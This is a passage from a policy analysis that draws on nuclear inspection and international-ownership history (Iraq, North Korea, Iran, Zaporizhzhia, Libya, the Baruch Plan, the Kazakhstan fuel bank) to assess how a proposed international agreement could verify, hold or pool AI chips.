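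The inspected fuel would have let Iraq skip the hardest step in building a bomb. American, British, French and Russian weapon designers concluded in 1992 that Iraq's main program might have needed at least three more years. According to FAS, several experts familiar with the inspections thought Iraq could have built a device in 6 to 24 months with the seized fuel.

Iraq may have thought about this shortcut before the Kuwait crisis. A 1987 Iraqi study estimated that the largest secret plant would take about 24 months to produce its first 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium if it started from 1.7 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and about 40 months if it started from natural uranium. Albright notes that Iraq held a safeguarded stock from Italy of almost exactly that size and enrichment. The study's author denied knowing where the uranium would come from, and Iraq never diverted the Italian stock.

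After the war, the IAEA began taking environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret work, and sought access to more places. These changes would help inspectors find a hidden plant, but would not show them what a government planned to do with material it had honestly declared.

### North Korea cuts the seals

Inspectors saw almost everything in North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea shut down its small reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. About 8,000 of its spent fuel rods sat in sealed canisters in a cooling pond. The Independent reported an American and UN estimate that the rods held enough plutonium for up to five weapons. The United States wanted them out of the country, but the agreement put off their removal until the new reactors were well under way, and they stayed in the pond for eight years.

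Two IAEA inspectors lived at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002), and 15 cameras recorded around the clock. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the fuel oil deliveries stopped soon afterwards. On December 12, North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart its nuclear facilities.

The IAEA (2002) reported that North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor on December 21, and then those on the fuel pond. On December 23 and 24 it did the same at the fuel fabrication plant and the reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. According to a later IAEA account, North Korean workers covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while the inspectors stood by. About a hundred officials and staff watched as workers dismantled the monitoring equipment, but the inspectors saved the tapes.

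According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, North Korea ordered the inspectors out on December 27, 2002, and they left on December 31. IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei said their departure would practically end the agency's ability to monitor the program (PBS, 2002). On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. A country could ignore the twelve-month notice period in the MIRI draft just as easily.

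Other governments therefore had 19 days of warning before they lost sight of the rods. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that North Korea could extract weapons-grade plutonium within weeks. Washington reacted fairly mildly until officials heard that North Korea also wanted the cameras removed, according to the newspaper's *N. Korea Plans to Reopen Nuclear Power Facilities*. The IAEA's governing board condemned the restart on January 6 and referred the matter to the Security Council in February. The Council expressed concern in April but took no further action.

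North Korea announced later in 2003 that it had reprocessed all the rods. In January 2004 it showed the empty pond to Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist. It tested its first nuclear device on October 9, 2006, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the program five days later.

In 1994, when North Korea took these same rods out of the reactor, the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb Yongbyon before former President Jimmy Carter negotiated an alternative. In early 2003, the United States was about to invade Iraq, and North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces within range of Seoul. Governments had better information in 2002 than in 1994 but did less in response. Diplomats then had nearly four years to prevent a nuclear test they knew might come, and they held several rounds of six-country talks during that time.

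### Iran's missing uranium

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The inspectors calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kg at that level is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, by the standard formula. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.

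The inspections gave plenty of warning, because the IAEA had reported on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% every few months since 2021. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). The visit did not happen, because Israel began bombing on June 13. The United States joined the attack nine days later.

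The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. It also ended inspections at every bombed site, and Iran had not let inspectors back into any of them by November 2026 (Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). A second war began on February 28, 2026, and intense fighting wound down in April with no negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear work.

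In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, asked the Council for immediate access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

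Grossi's report of November 13 stated that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The agency had also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichment. At a press conference on November 18, Grossi said he could not tell where Iran's material was or what had happened to it, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The gap in inspections, which had been almost daily, had grown to about 17 months.

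Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was still near Isfahan (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels there. Inspectors have never seen the Isfahan enrichment plant and do not know exactly where it is, though diplomats suspect it is in the same tunnels.

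Iran's nuclear progress since the strikes is unknown. No public evidence shows that it has enriched the uranium further or built a weapon. But a few hundred modern centrifuges could finish the enrichment for one bomb within weeks, and a hidden workshop could hold that many. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, so the department's own sources may well be incomplete.

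Iran refuses to readmit inspectors without a wider political agreement. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors must wait until the war had ended permanently and the US had met Iran's conditions. He suspected that the IAEA wanted to visit the bombed sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. Iran has also accused Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as a cover for attacks.

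Iran has reasons to keep inspectors away from a hidden stock, so these complaints may be an excuse. But they are hard to dismiss completely, because military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. The MIRI draft would create the same problem for chips, because its register of clusters could also be used as a list of targets.

Bombing could stop a data center more reliably than it stopped Iran's nuclear program, because chips need electricity and cooling to run, while uranium can sit in a tunnel without power. But a government that expected an attack could switch its chips off, hide them and reinstall them later, as Iraq hid its reactor fuel on a farm.

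### An invader takes an inspected plant

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine is the largest in Europe, and its six reactors used to supply about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. Russian troops captured it on March 4, 2022, eight days after the invasion began, in fighting that set fire to a training building. Ukraine had not broken any nuclear rules. IAEA safeguards are meant to detect a government's misuse of its own material, and they include no means of defending a site against an army.

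After Russia captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, Ukrainian operators kept working there under Russian command. Within days, the IAEA temporarily lost the remote signal from its monitoring equipment at the plant. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi led a team there on September 1 and left inspectors on site. That month the IAEA's board called on Russia to leave. In October President Putin signed a decree making the plant Russian state property, and Russia still held it more than three years after the capture.

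Russia gained little electricity by seizing Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. All six reactors have been shut down since September 2022, and the plant has repeatedly lost the outside power it needs for cooling. Russia also didn't need the fuel for weapons, since it has plenty of its own. But depriving Ukraine of the plant's electricity was reason enough for an enemy to take it.

Capturing a data center near a border would similarly deprive its owners of computing power, even if the invader could not run the chips. The owners could do more to prepare, however. The United States had warned of a Russian invasion for months, which was too little time to move six reactors but enough to ship out or destroy a data center's chips.

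### Material that left the country

Iraq's inspected nuclear fuel was still dangerous after the 1991 war, so the IAEA had it removed. The IAEA reported that the unused fuel went to the Soviet Union under a contract with its atomic energy ministry. The last of the used fuel left Iraq by air in February 1994, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1994).

Iraq then became a test of how much removing bomb material helps. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not return for four years. By then Iraq had thousands of trained nuclear workers but no bomb material to seize. Albright cites a CIA estimate that without sanctions or inspections, Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough for a bomb. He thought buying material illegally abroad could cut that to less than a year. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq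 had not restarted its nuclear weapons program.

Libya gave up its weapons program as well as its nuclear material. It had secretly bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but had assembled only a few small groups of test centrifuges. It began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, and Western governments intercepted a ship carrying more parts that October. In December, Libya announced that it would abandon the program.

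American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment from Libya to Tennessee in January 2004, and a ship carried away much more in March. Libya also sent Russia unused reactor fuel containing about 13 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly as much as Iraq's unused fuel contained in 1990. The removal was finished about three months after Libya's announcement.

The last batch of spent fuel stayed in Libya until 2009. According to leaked American diplomatic cables, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, suddenly stopped its shipment that November because he was annoyed at how other governments had treated him. About 5 kg of highly enriched uranium sat in lightly guarded casks for a month before he relented. Libya had cooperated for six years by then, but the remaining fuel still gave Gaddafi something to bargain with.

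Rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011 with help from NATO aircraft, and Libya later split between rival governments. In 2023 the IAEA reported ten drums of natural uranium missing from a site outside government control. An armed group in eastern Libya said it had found them nearby. The uranium was of little use without centrifuges, which Libya had handed over.

Gaddafi's fall also gave other governments a reason not to give up their weapons programs, as he had. North Korean officials have often cited Libya to explain why they keep their nuclear weapons. A state deciding whether to send its AI chips abroad would probably ask what protection it would get in return.

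In December 2015, under its nuclear agreement with six world powers, Iran sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium. The agreement limited Iran to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium but allowed it to keep thousands of centrifuges running, so it could still make more.

The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran exceeded the limit in July 2019 and began enriching to 60% in April 2021. It could not use the uranium it had shipped to Russia, so it had to produce its stock again, and other governments could watch that stock grow for six years. The shipment delayed Iran, but after the agreement failed, its centrifuges steadily replaced the uranium it had given up.

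Like Iran, a state that sent its AI chips abroad but kept its chip factories could replace what it gave up. Iraq and Libya could not easily do so.

### Warning without a response

IAEA inspectors reliably measured the declared nuclear material in Iraq, North Korea and Iran, so the agency knew how much there was until it lost access.

More frequent inspections would have helped in Iraq but not in North Korea, where inspectors were present all the time. Other governments' response there depended on their fear of war and their other commitments. Inspections in Iran led to a much stronger response, partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons and could do less damage in return. Without inspectors, however, the countries that attacked Iran could not tell whether they had eliminated the main danger.

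An AI agreement would need the quickest response in the United States and China, the two countries where using force is most dangerous. Other governments would probably hesitate to act there for at least as long as they did over North Korea.

Nuclear material also takes weeks or longer to turn into a weapon, whereas an AI chip could start forbidden training immediately, without being moved. The 100,000-chip site in the worked example could pass the MIRI draft's ceiling in under three hours, so if the IAEA's rule for scheduling inspections applied to it, inspectors would have to check it every few hours.

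North Korea's timetable shows how slow a response could be compared with a training run. If a government had begun the 58-day training run on the day North Korea sent its notice, the run would have been a third complete when the inspectors left and more than 40% complete when the IAEA's board condemned the restart. By the time the Security Council imposed sanctions, the government could have finished 24 such runs.

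Moving the chips abroad would slow a government that tried to take them back, but the states that gave up nuclear material or equipment did so under heavy pressure. Iraq gave up its fuel after losing a war, Libya gave up its centrifuges while it feared one, and Iran shipped its uranium abroad in return for sanctions relief. Similar pressure might work on states with few chips, but it is unlikely to work on the United States or China.

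## International ownership of nuclear material, from the 1946 plan to the Kazakhstan fuel bank

The IAEA's inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran checked plants that belonged to the governments under inspection. In 1946, eleven years before the agency existed, a panel of American advisers predicted that this kind of arrangement would fail. The panel's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international authority own and run every part of the nuclear industry that could lead to a bomb.

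David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the panel. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and three business executives. They advised a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, so historians call their work the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

### Why the panel rejected inspection alone

The panel first looked for a workable inspection system, and after seven weeks its members agreed that there wasn't one. Reactors and enrichment plants do much the same work whether their owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that many proposals of the period began by stating that nuclear energy has both civilian and military uses.

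The panel also had practical objections. By one estimate, guarding a single enrichment plant against theft would take 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, which the panel thought Americans would resent as much as anyone. Few talented people would want such a job, and an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind in the technology it was supposed to understand.

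The figure of 300 inspectors turned out to be too high, because instruments now do much of the monitoring. The IAEA covers declared sites worldwide with a few hundred inspectors. The political objection has held up better, since a government that owns the plants can expel the inspectors, as North Korea did.

The panel instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under license, such as making medical isotopes or generating power with fuel leased from the Authority. Each kilowatt generated in licensed reactors would require about one kilowatt generated in the Authority's own reactors, so the Authority would produce roughly half of all nuclear power.

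International ownership would have made violations much easier to recognize. Only the Authority would have been allowed to mine uranium, so any other mine would have been illegal, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore.

The same rule would remove the hardest task in the MIRI draft, which is telling permitted computing from forbidden training. If an international body were the only lawful owner of large clusters, inspectors could treat any other large cluster as a violation without knowing what it was computing.

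But international ownership would have been cheap in 1946, when uranium had few commercial uses and governments had built nearly all the nuclear plants. Buying the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents that the five largest American owners had at the end of 2025 would cost $210 billion to $440 billion at the chip prices in the worked example, not counting the buildings. The international body would also have to take over the ordinary commercial services that run on the same chips.

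### What would happen if a government seized a plant

The panel admitted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the host country's army, and that a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". Instead, the Authority's charter would protect the plants and stockpiles by spreading them among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could take over those on theirs and be no worse off.

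A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. In the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the panel estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. To preserve that delay, the Authority would keep its stockpiles small and choose plant designs that were hard to convert.

An AI data center would give much less time, only 58 days in the worked example, because whoever seized it would not have to build anything.

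The 1946 plan also assumed that the danger was one country getting ahead of the others. If a government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would protect themselves by making bombs too. The same approach makes sense for someone who mainly fears that one state will use AI to dominate the rest. MIRI mainly fears an AI that no government can control, and a race among all the countries that host chips would be the worst response to that danger. Other states would have to disable the seized chips instead of trying to match them with their own.

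Spreading the plants among countries would have ended the United States' lead, since all the important ones were on American soil. Spreading chips would have a similar effect, since giving the United States and China equal shares would mean moving almost a third of the world's AI computing capacity to China.

### Denatured material

The panel hoped the Authority could "denature" the material it leased out. Bomb material consists mainly of one isotope, or variety, of uranium or plutonium. Mixing in another isotope of the same element can make it unsuitable for a bomb but still usable as reactor fuel. A chemical plant cannot separate the two isotopes because they behave alike chemically. The panel guessed that a government that diverted denatured fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

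Secrecy rules kept the panel from publishing the technical details, and some of the public mistook denaturing for a guarantee. In April 1946 twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, issued a correction, which appears in the US Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They thought a government would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had a plant. They warned against relying on denaturing for even a year's delay unless there was good reason to believe no such plant existed.

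They added that for some materials, denaturing would only make a bomb much less effective. This proved true of plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with the kind of plutonium that power reactors produce. Denaturing worked much better for uranium, and Russia relied on it when it diluted uranium from its warheads into fuel. A slowed-down AI chip is more like denatured plutonium, because it is less effective but still usable.

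### Control first or disarmament first

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman to represent the United States, presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

Baruch kept the international authority but allowed for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous plants, whereas the panel had wanted ownership. He also added punishment, which the panel had hardly discussed. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift and certain penalties for offenses such as seizing a plant, and suggested that individuals could face trial as at Nuremberg. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), this automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and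 Lilienthal had recommended.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, submitted his own *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the National Library of New Zealand, gives the draft's main deadlines.

| Issue | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A treaty creating the Authority, which then takes control in stages | A treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons |
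| Existing bombs | Disposed of once the control system works | Destroyed within three months |
| Peaceful nuclear work | The Authority runs dangerous plants and licenses the rest | A separate proposal on control |
| Punishment | Immediate penalties, with no veto to protect violators | National laws within six months, and sanctions by the Security Council |

Each government's proposed order of steps would have left the other exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign geologists and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. In a report that the State Department published and Soviet officials could read, Barnard and colleagues had reassured Americans that if the plan collapsed partway, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position".

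Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed all its atomic weapons within three months, before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. On July 31, Gromyko told a committee of the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

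By December the two sides were no closer to agreement. Gromyko (1946) sent Moscow the text of Baruch's final recommendations in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. The recommendations put the ban on atomic weapons inside a treaty that would also set up the whole control system, because a ban alone could not protect countries that obeyed it. They also let the commission decide when each stage was complete. Most of its members sided with Washington, so the Soviet Union could not have counted on a date for the end of the American stockpile.

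### The fight over the veto

Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself after breaking the atomic agreement. He calculated that a government might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for long debates.

The Soviet Union would not give up its veto in the Security Council. Its own plan left sanctions to the Council, where it could block them. Baruch's plan would have put Soviet conduct before a body that Moscow expected to be hostile.

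The veto was probably not worth so much trouble. Punishing a great power for seizing atomic plants would probably have meant war, and the other powers would have decided whether to fight regardless of the voting rules. Removing the veto would have mattered more for lesser offenses, such as an unlicensed mine, for which trade penalties might have been enough. The MIRI draft instead keeps the veto.

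At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals. Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a collection of reporting from that year, describes Gromyko asking once more for an early ban, but the report that the commission adopted kept the ban inside the larger treaty. The Soviet Union abstained. According to OSTI, an information office of the US Energy Department, Moscow said it did so because the proposal did not prohibit the bomb. OSTI considers the plan dead by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. The United Nations record of a later Security Council debate shows the Soviet delegation still arguing that the commission's task had included prohibiting atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

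A better sequence might not have saved the talks. Papers from Stalin's personal archive, the subject of the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show how Moscow handled the negotiations. The introduction to the same papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs throughout.

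Still, the dispute over the order of steps could easily recur between governments that wanted an agreement on AI. If Washington proposed to keep its chips running at home while foreign inspectors toured Chinese chip factories, Beijing would have reason to see the proposal as another Baruch Plan. If Beijing proposed that both sides promptly destroy most of their chips, before anyone had checked for hidden Chinese chips, Washington could raise the same objection Baruch did. It would help if both sides took small steps on the same day. The MIRI draft takes this approach by setting a common 120-day deadline for registering chips, though the United States would keep its much larger stock afterwards.

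### Surplus plutonium that stayed at home

Governments later tried to put a smaller amount of material in international hands. In 1953 President Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other material to an international agency. The resulting agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 but became mainly an inspector and adviser. Its members kept their plants and nearly all their material.

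The IAEA's founding statute did give it one power to hold material. Kupp (1983), in *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage*, traces this power to a 1956 provision on the agency's own projects. The IAEA may require members to deposit plutonium and similar material that they do not need for peaceful work, and must return it promptly when they request it for permitted uses. The depositor would still own the material while the agency held it.

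The agency has never used this power. In June 1976 its head set up a small working group to study the issues, and the IAEA Bulletin reported that separated plutonium would probably accumulate for the rest of the century. Separated plutonium is easier to steal and to make into a bomb than the spent fuel it comes from.

In December 1978 the IAEA convened experts from most of the countries with advanced nuclear programs to design an international plutonium storage scheme. They spent three years on a single plan. In early 1982 a group of developing countries proposed a looser scheme, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original (de Montmollin 1983, *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*). The experts sent all three to the IAEA's governing board without recommending any, and governments adopted none.

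Some participants in the talks, including Britain, were willing to change very little. In 1982 a British minister told Parliament that his government had taken a full part in the talks but did not expect Britain to store any plutonium except what its own reprocessing plants produced (UK Parliament's *Plutonium storage*). An international store in Britain would therefore have held material that was already there, with more IAEA supervision.

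Turrentine (1983), an American arms control official, wrote in *International Plutonium Storage* that the remaining task was to find a scheme attractive to the countries holding the plutonium. Those countries had little to gain from one, because their plutonium was already under IAEA inspection and depositing it would only have required them to ask a new authority before using it.

Owners of idle AI chips would feel the same way after a ban on large training runs. They could also more easily deny having a surplus, because almost any chip can earn some money running inference.

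### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA finally acquired a nuclear stockpile in 2019. It keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan as a reserve for countries that lose their normal fuel supply. According to the IAEA, that is typically enough for the first fuel load of one 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three later refuelings. The reserve is about a tenth of what Russia shipped to the United States in a full year of the Megatons to Megawatts program.

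The bank was meant to help limit the spread of enrichment plants. A country that worries about being cut off by its suppliers might build its own enrichment plant, which it could then use to make bomb material. A guaranteed reserve removes one reason to build one.

Voluntary contributions of $150 million covered the cost of setting up the bank and running it for ten years, according to NS Energy. The money came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and from the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan.

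The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it in July 2011. The two sides signed a host agreement in August 2015, along with a technical agreement and a contract with the Ulba plant. The IAEA Bulletin reported that, under the host agreement, the IAEA owns and controls the uranium, Kazakhstan operates the store, and Kazakh law governs safety and security. IAEA inspectors also check the material, as they would any other.

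The IAEA still needed permission to move the fuel through neighboring countries. AKIpress (2019) lists transit agreements with China and Russia, as well as contracts with Kazakh and Russian transport companies. The first uranium arrived in October 2019 and the rest in December, nine years after the board's decision.

A country can buy from the bank only if it has lost its fuel supply for non-commercial reasons and cannot replace it on the market, from another government or in any other way. According to The Astana Times, it must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA in force, among other conditions. No country is publicly known to have bought fuel from the bank.

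That does not make the bank a failure, since countries can rely on a reserve without using it. But the reserve holds less than 1% of the fuel the world's reactors use in a year, so it could help only one or two countries at a time. NucNet mentions two other IAEA-approved guarantees, a Russian reserve at Angarsk and a British promise of enrichment services.

### Why governments agreed to the bank

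Donors paid for new uranium to stock the Kazakhstan fuel bank, so no government had to hand over its own, and countries that buy from the bank keep the right to enrich uranium themselves. The IAEA also promised that the bank would not disrupt the commercial market, so the uranium producers who had fought over Russian warhead fuel had much less to object to. By contrast, governments in the plutonium storage talks had been asked to hand over material they already held, and under the Baruch Plan they would have had to hand over their whole nuclear industry.

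The dispute over order never arose, because no country had to disarm before another. Russia and China only had to let the shipments through. If either had refused, the IAEA would have needed another route or host, but neither country would have gained a military advantage.

Seizing the uranium would also be of little use to Kazakhstan's government, because the country has no enrichment plant. Further enrichment could turn the 90 tonnes into material for roughly a hundred bombs, based on the proportions of the Russian deal and the IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb. But Kazakhstan would have to build a plant or send the uranium to a country that had one, and the IAEA would notice that the uranium was gone long before a bomb was ready.

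### A bank for computing

A fuel bank for chips would be a small pool of AI chips that donors buy and an international agency owns. The agency would promise computing time to countries that obeyed an AI agreement but lost access to chips or cloud services for political reasons. This would give countries with few chips a reason to join, and would give the agency practice in running a site before it was asked to hold surrendered chips.

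The $150 million spent on the fuel bank would buy about 4,800 H100s at the worked example's prices. They would draw about 7 megawatts, which most countries could easily supply. A host that seized them would gain little at first, because they would take more than three years to repeat the largest training runs of 2025. If training methods improved threefold a year, that time would drop in a little over two years to less than the 90 days that other countries were assumed to need for a response. But the pool would fail the stricter test immediately, because it could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling in about two and a half days.

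A chip bank could not leave its stock unused, as the IAEA does with its uranium. At the worked example's rate of decline, chips bought for $150 million would be worth about $40 million after five years. The bank would do better to rent them out and keep the right to interrupt ordinary customers when a member needed the capacity. The rent would bring in almost $100 million in the first year and could pay for replacements.

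Members would have to trust a promise of computing more than a promise of fuel, because the agency could cut off rented computing but not uranium it had already delivered. Release rules written in advance, like those of the fuel bank, would matter more to customers than the chips.

The Kazakhstan fuel bank is much weaker evidence that governments would let an international agency take over chips they already own. They refused to let one take over their surplus plutonium, which was worth far less to them than chips are and was already under inspection.
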